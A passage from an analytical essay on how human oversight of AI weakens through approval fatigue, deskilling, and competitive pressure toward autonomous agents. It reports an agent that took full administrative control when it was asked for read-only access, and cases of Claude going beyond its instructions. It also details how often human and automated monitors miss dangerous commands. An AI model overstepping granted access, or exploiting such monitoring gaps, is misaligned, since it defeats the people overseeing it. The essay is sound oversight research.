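times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. If half the items are faulty, this threshold is 1. It is 9 if a tenth are faulty and 999 if one in a thousand is. The more reliable the assistant, the more evidence its reviewer needs before she objects, and the more of the less obvious faults she lets through.

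That rule minimises the number of mistakes, which is a poor aim when some mistakes do far more damage than others. If missing a fault does 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, the threshold should be 100 times lower. A reviewer would have to adjust her threshold for each item according to what is at stake, which is hard to do after approving several hundred harmless items in a row.

Adding reviewers does not always help. If each of three people judges an item correctly with probability p, independently of the others, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is lower than p when p is below one half. In the experiment with the 10% share, the majority verdict of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student.

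Changing what reviewers experience is more promising. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Some of the images are test items, and people are told whether they labeled those correctly. For some participants, the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test items to 50% while keeping it at 20% among the ordinary images. Those participants missed fewer cancerous cells, and their errors were more evenly divided between misses and false alarms. By the same logic, a hospital could slip deliberately bad schedules into the bed manager's queue to keep her alert. This would take up some of her time and lead her to reject some good schedules.

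### The permission prompts of a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it stopped by default to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, but rejected 39% of plans when the agent showed them the work it intended to do.

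Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of neglect on its own. The contrast with plans is more informative. A user reviewing a plan judges whether it matches what she wants, which she knows better than the agent does, whereas a permission prompt may be her hundredth that day and requires her to judge whether a line of code is safe to run. But users may reject a plan just to change one detail, and Anthropic did not plant any bad plans. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they notice flawed ones or will keep making the planning decisions.

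Many users had stopped answering prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, or had switched on a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that allowed some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

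To find out whether the remaining approvals involved any review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The researchers then gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%.

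Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full set of results.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this test, people rarely noticed what the automated check overlooked, although that is the usual argument for keeping a person in the process. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the check, or about 5%, a lower rate than for the commands it blocked. Adding a tester to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

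More testers would have helped only if it took few objections to stop a command. If three people each had an independent 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command, a majority vote would stop about 5% of such commands. Letting any one person block a command would stop about 35%, though the gain would be smaller in practice because people tend to miss the same things.

The detection rate also fell as the number of prompts rose. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one such command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Still, Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention would predict this fall. The detection rate was low from the start, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

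The test's artificial setup could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, and the survey of automation bias suggests that developers guarding their own work might do considerably better. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic was also measuring its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions were safe.

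Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the automated check. Because these rates cover only flagged sessions, they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

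### The automated check becomes the default

Anthropic first offered the automated check, called auto mode, as an option. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave "approval fatigue" as the reason and reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. From 14 August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, with large business customers to follow. On 22 October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default the following week, although the figures it had published all came from Claude Code.

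In auto mode, the agent acts without asking unless the check blocks the action. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the default has moved from level 5 (acting if the human approves) to roughly level 7 (acting, then telling the human).

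The change was reasonable, given what Anthropic knew. Its users were approving almost everything, a quarter of sessions began with no checks, and the automated check stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. In one case inside the company, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control, and the check detected the mismatch. Developers also prefer not to answer a hundred prompts a day, and business teams that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though those teams may already have differed from the others.

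An automated check is also easier to improve than a tired person's review. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked one such check with artificial examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. When Apollo tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened check caught about half of those it would previously have missed. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

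Yet the drift argument also predicts this sequence. Claude Code's users stopped reading the prompts, and the company later removed most of them. As in the imaginary hospital, substitution came first and the formal change followed. Nobody had to want people to lose control, because each step improved on how people were actually behaving.

Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The average user clicks through partly because the product shows dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. If organisations judge each new form of automation against people whose attention earlier automation has worn down, the standard it has to meet keeps falling. In its earlier article, Anthropic conceded that the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully. At that time, the check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which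 Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check therefore has to determine what the user meant as well as what is dangerous. The user used to settle what she meant by answering the prompt, but in auto mode she does so only if the check refers the question back to her.

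The change is arguably not drift in the full sense, because Anthropic intended it, made it openly with data and a date, and left it easy to reverse. Users can leave auto mode with a keystroke, and administrators can switch it off for a whole organisation. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. To follow that advice, users have to recognise such a change during a session they have mostly stopped watching.

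Filtering could even improve what is left of human review, because a larger share of the actions people see would be dangerous. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate Anthropic reported for the earlier version). About 18% of the blocked actions would then be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions. A person who saw only the blocked actions would have good reason to pay attention, but she would never see the dangerous actions that the check had allowed.

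In practice, people see few of the blocked actions either. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, also uses an automated reviewer, which blocks around 4% of the actions it examines. The reviewer sends a blocked action back to the agent first, and only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all.

### Surrender or supervision

People who stop approving each step may still be watching. Anthropic published evidence on this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), six months before it changed the default. The study drew on millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the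 agent's starting and stopping.

Anthropic interpreted the rise in auto-approval as a change in how experienced users oversee the agent, although it also looks like people handing over more control as they get used to the tool. In its account, experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, as a good manager does with a trusted employee. Their higher rate of interruptions suggests that they are monitoring it. The company argued that oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require users to approve every action.

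The interruptions are weaker evidence that users are monitoring the agent than they seem. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing permission, while those who have turned approval off can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were paying less attention. A fair comparison would add refusals to interruptions for both groups, but the published figures count only interruptions.

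In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as the rest of the sample, they correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. That alone does not show neglect, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and many need no correction.

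The figures also do not show that individuals changed. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic noted that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that manual approval, the default setting, pushes new users towards approving each step.

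Anthropic also suggested that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in. Only one of the studies here tested this directly, and it offers little support. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who often delegated work to AI agents found no more silent faults than the others did, though with 36 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants inspected work that an agent had already carried out, much as a monitoring user does, and they repaired 39% of the silent faults. Monitoring may well be better than clicking through prompts, but neither set of figures shows that it is good enough.

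Monitoring also gets harder as the work grows. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Monitoring is easier in software, because developers can run a program to see whether it works. A board that delegates a budget has no such test, so moving from approval to monitoring could leave it with much less control than a programmer would have.

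The agent initiates much of the supervision that remains. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. An agent that asks when it is unsure is safer than one that guesses, but it also decides when to involve the user and which approaches to show her, which gives it some control over the agenda. If it is wrong but not unsure, it will not ask, and the user has to notice the mistake unprompted.

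## How people lose the ability to decide alone

A hospital bed manager who approves an AI's schedules without reading them could go back to writing them herself if she still knows how. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. If that happened to her, she could no longer write the schedules herself, even if the hospital's rules still allowed it.

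*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may overcorrect like a beginner, making the process swing back and forth. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

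Bainbridge made a similar argument about judgement. People struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. The automated plants of the early 1980s still had supervisors who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a worry that these plants depended on skills the next generation would never acquire.

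Her paper was an argument from engineering experience and did not measure how fast skills fade. Later studies have tested whether people learn less when a machine helps them from the start, and whether experts lose skills they already had. The evidence on learning is much stronger than the evidence on experts.

### A decision aid that disappears

Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dependency Dilemma*, gave people a predictive aid and then withdrew it without warning. Their working paper, *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (2022), reports the results in detail. The researchers recruited 291 people online in Great Britain to play 12 investment games of five rounds each. In every round, participants saw forecasts from four fictitious experts and then chose between a stock and a bond. The experts' reliability followed a hidden pattern. For example, one expert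 was right 80% of the time in a good economy and only half the time in a bad one. Participants got feedback after each choice, and the researchers told them that working out the pattern would earn them money.

During the first six games, 149 participants also saw the predictions of a machine-learning model that had learned the pattern, while the other 142 never saw them. The table gives the share of correct choices.

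| | Games 1–6 | Games 7–12, with no aid for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Group that began with the aid | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Group that never had it | 60.2% | 65.1% |

People with the aid chose correctly 11.5 percentage points more often than the unaided group, but after it was removed they chose correctly 3.2 points less often than that group. The gap was nearly 5 points in the first two games after the removal, and then became too small to distinguish from chance. People who had used the aid had still learned something. In their first game without it they chose correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the unaided group in its first game, when its members were complete beginners. That was about half the progress the unaided group had made by then.

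Participants also became less likely to override the model as they played more games. Bauer and colleagues estimate that the probability fell by 1.6 percentage points per game overall, and by 2 points when the model's prediction was wrong. The second estimate rests on only 678 cases and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). People therefore seem to have relied on the model more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

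Participants would have earned more by always following the model. It was right 84.8% of the time, and they overrode about 21% of its predictions. Because they scored only 71.7%, roughly four out of five overrides must have replaced a correct prediction with a wrong choice.

By chance, about 18 people saw the model get its first prediction wrong. They overrode it more often from then on, and after it was removed they chose correctly 65.4% of the time, about as often as people who had never had it. This suggests that seeing the model make an early mistake protects learning, although 18 people are too few to be sure.

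### Doctors who already had the skill

Nobody in that experiment already had the skill, so it can't show whether an aid erodes existing expertise. The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting these growths. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on.

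The researchers compared only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The odds of finding one were 31% lower after the introduction, adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long each examination took, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried. Detection with the software on was 25.3% in the later period, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Changes in patients or workload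 might explain why both later figures were low. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit, because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened from using it.

The fall was also much larger among the five women doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%). The men's change could easily be due to chance. Some of the overall fall may therefore be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back.

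Even if the software did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be closer to the complacency seen in people who monitor machines than to the decay of skill Bainbridge described, and it might reverse quickly.

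A Norwegian trial fits that interpretation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had such software, while they used it and after it was removed. Overall, the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Inexperienced doctors found more while using the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors were measurably better or worse once it was removed.

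The Norwegian results do not refute the Polish ones. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software was withdrawn, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian study counted growths of a certain size, while the Polish one counted adenomas of any size. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

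### Learning to program with an assistant

Chatbots and coding assistants can do far more of a task than software that marks growths on a screen. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 professional developers learning Trio, a programming library new to them. Half did the coding tasks with an AI assistant and half without (Aktagon, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

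The unassisted group scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on the quiz. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average developer in that group did better than about 77% of the assisted group. With only 52 people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Screen recordings showed that developers who used the assistant to understand the work kept more of what they learned than those who had it do the work. But the developers chose how to use it, so the recordings can't establish that the method caused the difference. The quiz also came soon after the tasks, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of assisted work.

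Larger trials found a similar pattern. In experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 participants, people did better while they had AI help, but once it was removed they did worse than those who had never had it, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, report that people who mainly asked for solutions did worse than on their own earlier test, while those who asked for hints improved. They also report that people who had lost the AI skipped problems about twice as often as the comparison group, although wrong answers were not penalized. People may therefore have done worse partly because they were less willing to try.

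### How the loss feeds itself

Dependence could reinforce itself. A hospital manager who relies on the software gets less practice, so she finds checking harder and makes more mistakes when she does it. Relying on the software then becomes sensible. She practises even less, and the hospital has less reason to teach her job to anyone else.

The simplified case of Aghion and Tirole's model used earlier shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose the bed manager has the upgraded software, it shares her aims as closely as she believes, and checking is twice as hard for her because her skills have declined.

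| | Manager with her skills intact | Manager whose checking costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Software's real authority | 73% | 81% |
| Her payoff with the software | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Her payoff if the software is withdrawn | 0.50 | 0.25 |

As long as the software works, losing her skills has almost no effect on how well she does. If it is withdrawn, she does half as well as she would have with her skills intact. A hospital that judges by current results would see a gain of 0.01 from training her or a successor, and would probably spend the money on something else.

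Studies give some support to the first links in this chain, and Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) titled a case study of automation *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. In the investment game, relying on the machine reduced what people learned, but people with little skill were right to rely on it, since most of their overrides made things worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, found that people's performance with AI gave too high an estimate of how well they would do without it. Bauer and colleagues cite an earlier case study of accountants whose software had handled a company's fixed assets. Their loss of skill came to light only when they lost access to the software.

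These studies provide no evidence for the last step, in which organisations train fewer people. They follow individuals for between half an hour and a few years, and none measures how many newcomers an employer trains.

Visible mistakes can interrupt the process, as they seem to have done for the 18 people who saw the model fail at the start. But people need skill to notice a mistake that nobody points out. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners repaired far fewer of the silent faults than advanced programmers did. Participants in the investment game learned after every round whether the model had been right, but few real assistants give that feedback.

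### Delegation drift

Kuhn and colleagues use the term "delegation drift" for a gradual shift in which people consult AI earlier and earlier, until they ask it about a problem before thinking the problem through themselves. A bed manager might begin by sketching her own schedule and comparing it with the software's draft, but a year later open the draft first. She can still correct it, but she no longer has an independent view to compare it with, and she may not think of options it leaves out.

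The term describes one person's habits, so it is narrower than the drift from assistance into control. But those habits could contribute to that drift without anyone deciding to delegate more.

Kuhn and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. Their main experimental evidence is the investment game, which measured something slightly different. The prediction was on the screen from the start of every round, so participants could not choose when to see it. They followed it more often as the games went on, but nobody recorded whether they had formed their own opinion first. Sessions also lasted only 31 minutes on average.

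Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study of students who gave feedback on each other's work, in which access to AI reduced independent evaluation and the effect grew with repeated use. This is closer to what they describe, but it still doesn't show that people consult the AI earlier over time. To test that, researchers would need to record, over months, what people do before they open the assistant. For now, there is some experimental evidence that reliance grows, and it is a plausible guess that it develops through people consulting the AI earlier and earlier.

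People may not be able to keep their ability to decide alone just by knowing that AI assistance can weaken it. In a three-month study of chess clubs, all students received automatic tips from an AI tutor, and some could also ask for help at any time. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, those who could ask improved by 30%, and those who couldn't improved by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* adds that such help can hold learners back even when they know this.

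### Which skills are worth keeping

Many skills can be lost without much harm. In the investment game, the group that started with the aid made the correct choice 66.8% of the time over all 12 games, against 62.7% for the other group. Even if the 3.2-point penalty never faded, the aid would be worth having as long as it was available more than about 22% of the time. The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without the software, but about the same number of advanced ones, which are more dangerous. The study was too small to show whether they had missed anything serious.

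Kuhn and colleagues distinguish handing over routine work, which they consider mostly harmless, from handing over the reasoning through which people come to understand a subject. The skills that matter most for control are the ones people need to judge the AI's work and to manage without it. The bed manager can safely forget how to fill in the form, but if she forgets which wards can cope with a confused patient at night, she can no longer tell a good schedule from a bad one. She probably learned about the wards by writing schedules, and Bainbridge's argument implies that reading someone else's would not have taught her as much.

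AI can also build skills. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller gain remained a week later. Excluding students who admitted breaking the test rules reduced the estimated benefit of AI to 0.15 standard deviations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that the gains went mainly to students who had the AI explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it.

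Lira, Rogers and colleagues similarly found, in *Coach not crutch*, that people who practised writing with AI improved more than people who received feedback from experienced human editors. People who only saw a cover letter written by AI did as well as those who practised, so the benefit may have come largely from good examples. Together with the work on hints and solutions, these studies suggest that the effect on skill depends heavily on how people use the assistant. An employer who wants finished work quickly has little reason to encourage the slower use that builds skill.

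As a remedy, Bainbridge proposed that operators practice by running the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or on a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators evidently wanted to work by hand. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual.

There is less direct evidence than one might expect that such practice preserves ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI doing the work improved more slowly, except for those who appeared on the rosters of two major competitions that forbid AI. Preparing for a contest without AI may have kept them practising properly, but the study favours the explanation that these competitions select people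 who were already using AI to support their practice. The Polish doctors' experience suggests that practice without AI may not be enough, since their detection rate fell even though they worked without the software about half the time.

Bainbridge found it ironic that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

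Her remedy suits operational decisions better than strategic ones. A bed manager can write the schedule herself every Friday and find out by Monday how well it worked. A hospital board makes its budget only once a year, so it can't practise in the same way. If it let an assistant draft five budgets in a row, it might have few members left who had ever made one without the assistant.

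## Why competition favours removing the human

A hospital that understood these risks could tell its bed manager to check every schedule properly and to write one herself each week. Both would take staff time, and a rival that left everything to the software would avoid that expense. Anyone hoping to keep AI in an advisory role therefore has to explain why organisations that pay people to decide would not lose out to those that don't.

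### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would do best on some measure, but a tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick anyone, and he thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software. He concluded that people should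 expect very capable AI to work as a tool by default.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would abandon tool AIs even if they were safe, because agent AIs would outcompete them. One reason is speed. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 90 for the software and 10 for a person's review. Dropping the review saves a tenth of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If better software cuts its part to one minute, the job takes 11 minutes, and dropping the review makes it 11 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if one step takes a share h of the total time, speeding up the others can make the whole job at most 1/h times as fast. If staff account for half the delay in each of a trading firm's trades, a better algorithm can at most double the firm's speed.

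Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also limit itself to answering questions, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a tool. But an agent that can limit itself won't necessarily do so, and a user who wants a system that never acts has to trust it to hold back.

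Gwern also questions whether Google Maps is as passive as Karnofsky thought. So many drivers follow its routes that its advice changes the traffic, and sending each driver the quickest way can slow an area's roads for everyone. The software strongly influences where cars go, even though every driver is free to ignore its advice.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted the argument about speed for what he called tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, but not for strategic ones, which have higher stakes, less urgency and vaguer criteria. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them without losing much time. Choosing a strategy slowly doesn't prevent a fast response either. American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it still provides for a swift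 counterstrike. Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forced them out, and he called the arguments that competition would make them give it up "surprisingly weak".

Drexler makes a better case that leaders would keep formal authority than that they would keep real authority. He suggested that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick gut choice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that leader hasn't learned what the options are worth, so whoever wrote the menu holds most of the real authority. Drexler answered that developers can train an adviser to predict the results of each option without rewarding it for getting its advice accepted. But he also warned that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

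Agents have since spread, much as Gwern's essay predicted. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, uses driverless taxis to explain why. A taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and it has no time to consult anyone just before a collision. The passenger's loss of some control is therefore part of what makes the taxi useful.

The spread of agents shows that people will use them when they work, and that tool mode has not remained the default even where it was available, as with Claude Code. This doesn't settle the dispute with Drexler, because a taxi passenger still chooses the destination. The line between means and ends is less clear in office work. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it. If the agent departs from what the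 user meant, it can alter data, delete files or misallocate resources. Karnofsky was right that the two steps are easy to separate, since one language model can either suggest a command or run it, but that also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent.

### What a review is worth

Speed is only part of the cost of keeping a person involved. Suppose someone paid $60 an hour takes ten minutes to check each of an AI's decisions, so a check costs $10. The AI errs in 2% of cases, and the checker catches half of the errors. Checking 100 cases then costs $1,000 and prevents one error on average, so it pays only if an error costs more than $1,000. In general, an error has to cost more than

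c/(rd),

where c is the cost of a check, r is the AI's error rate and d is the share of errors that the checker catches.

If the AI improves until it errs in only 0.2% of cases, the threshold rises to $10,000, even if the checker still catches the same share of errors. She will probably catch a smaller share, because people miss proportionally more errors when errors are rare. The last row of the table uses a catch rate of 13.6%, the rate at which testers rejected dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

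| AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Checking pays if an error costs more than | The same, if the organisation bears a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.2% | 50% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.2% | 13.6% | about $37,000 | about $370,000 |

Dropping the checker is sensible if errors cost less than the threshold and the organisation pays for them itself. When other people bear the loss, an organisation can save money by dropping a check that prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose a hospital's software makes an error in 2% of bed schedules, each error does $5,000 worth of harm, and a $10 check catches half of them. Each check then prevents $50 of harm on average. If patients and their families bear nine-tenths of that harm, the check saves the hospital only $5, so the hospital gains by skipping it and the patients lose $45 each time. A hospital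 that keeps checking out of conscience spends a net $5 more per case than a rival that has stopped. Liability rules can shift the loss back to the hospital, so that being careful no longer puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

The calculation also assumes that a hospital checks either every case or none. If it can identify a tenth of cases that contains half the errors, the error rate in that group is 10%, and checking the group saves money once an error costs more than $200. For the remaining cases, the threshold rises to $1,800. Cost pressure therefore tends to limit people to the riskiest decisions before it removes them entirely. The hospital then depends on whatever selects the risky cases, which is likely to be more software.

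Agents make full review even harder. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay that compares delegating to AI with delegating to people, points out that an agent can make thousands of changes before a person completes one. Checking a thousand changes at ten minutes each would cost $10,000 and take a full-time employee more than four weeks, by which time a competitor could have released the product.

### When a person still adds accuracy

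So far the checker has only caught errors, but people also overrule machines that are right. Suppose each decision has two possible answers. The AI is right in a share a of cases, the person overrides it in a share o, and a share w of those overrides are correct. Together they are right in a share

a + o(2w − 1)

of cases. The person therefore improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are correct. In the investment game described earlier, only about one override in five was, so people did worse than the model would have done alone.

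Passing that test gets harder as the AI improves. If an AI is wrong in 30% of cases, a person has to find cases where it is wrong at least half the time, or about 1.7 times its usual rate. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, she has to find cases where it is at least 50 times as likely as usual to be wrong.

This has already happened in "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams. Gwern's essay traces how the people's part shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs did most of the playing, and people who were not grandmasters helped by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now mainly prepare openings before the game.

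Experiments in other fields found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI, and hurt where the AI was better. It tended to make decisions less accurate but to improve created content such as text. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, when AI was much weaker than it is today.

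In Anthropic's 2026 test, a person would have added almost nothing to the automated check, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment that year, programmers repaired more than a third of the agent's silent faults. The programmers had the task description, could run the program and had time to test it, while Anthropic's testers had to judge a single command in passing.

Chess also suits machines unusually well, because both players can see the whole board and nobody disputes what counts as winning. A hospital bed manager may know from a conversation that a patient is afraid of sharing a room, which no one has entered in the system. That gives her an advantage over the software, though the hospital can reduce it by recording more. She may also have a view on how much such a fear should count against a faster discharge. That depends partly on what the hospital is for, so nobody can settle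 it by checking a record of past accuracy.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that replacing people matters even when it makes every decision more accurate. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems openly, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

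Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, income would no longer flow mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want.

States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that runs on AI to a "rentier state", which lives on income from oil or similar sources. Such states depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their people. AI could supply a government with both revenue and policing.

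Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology can survive without healthy human followers.

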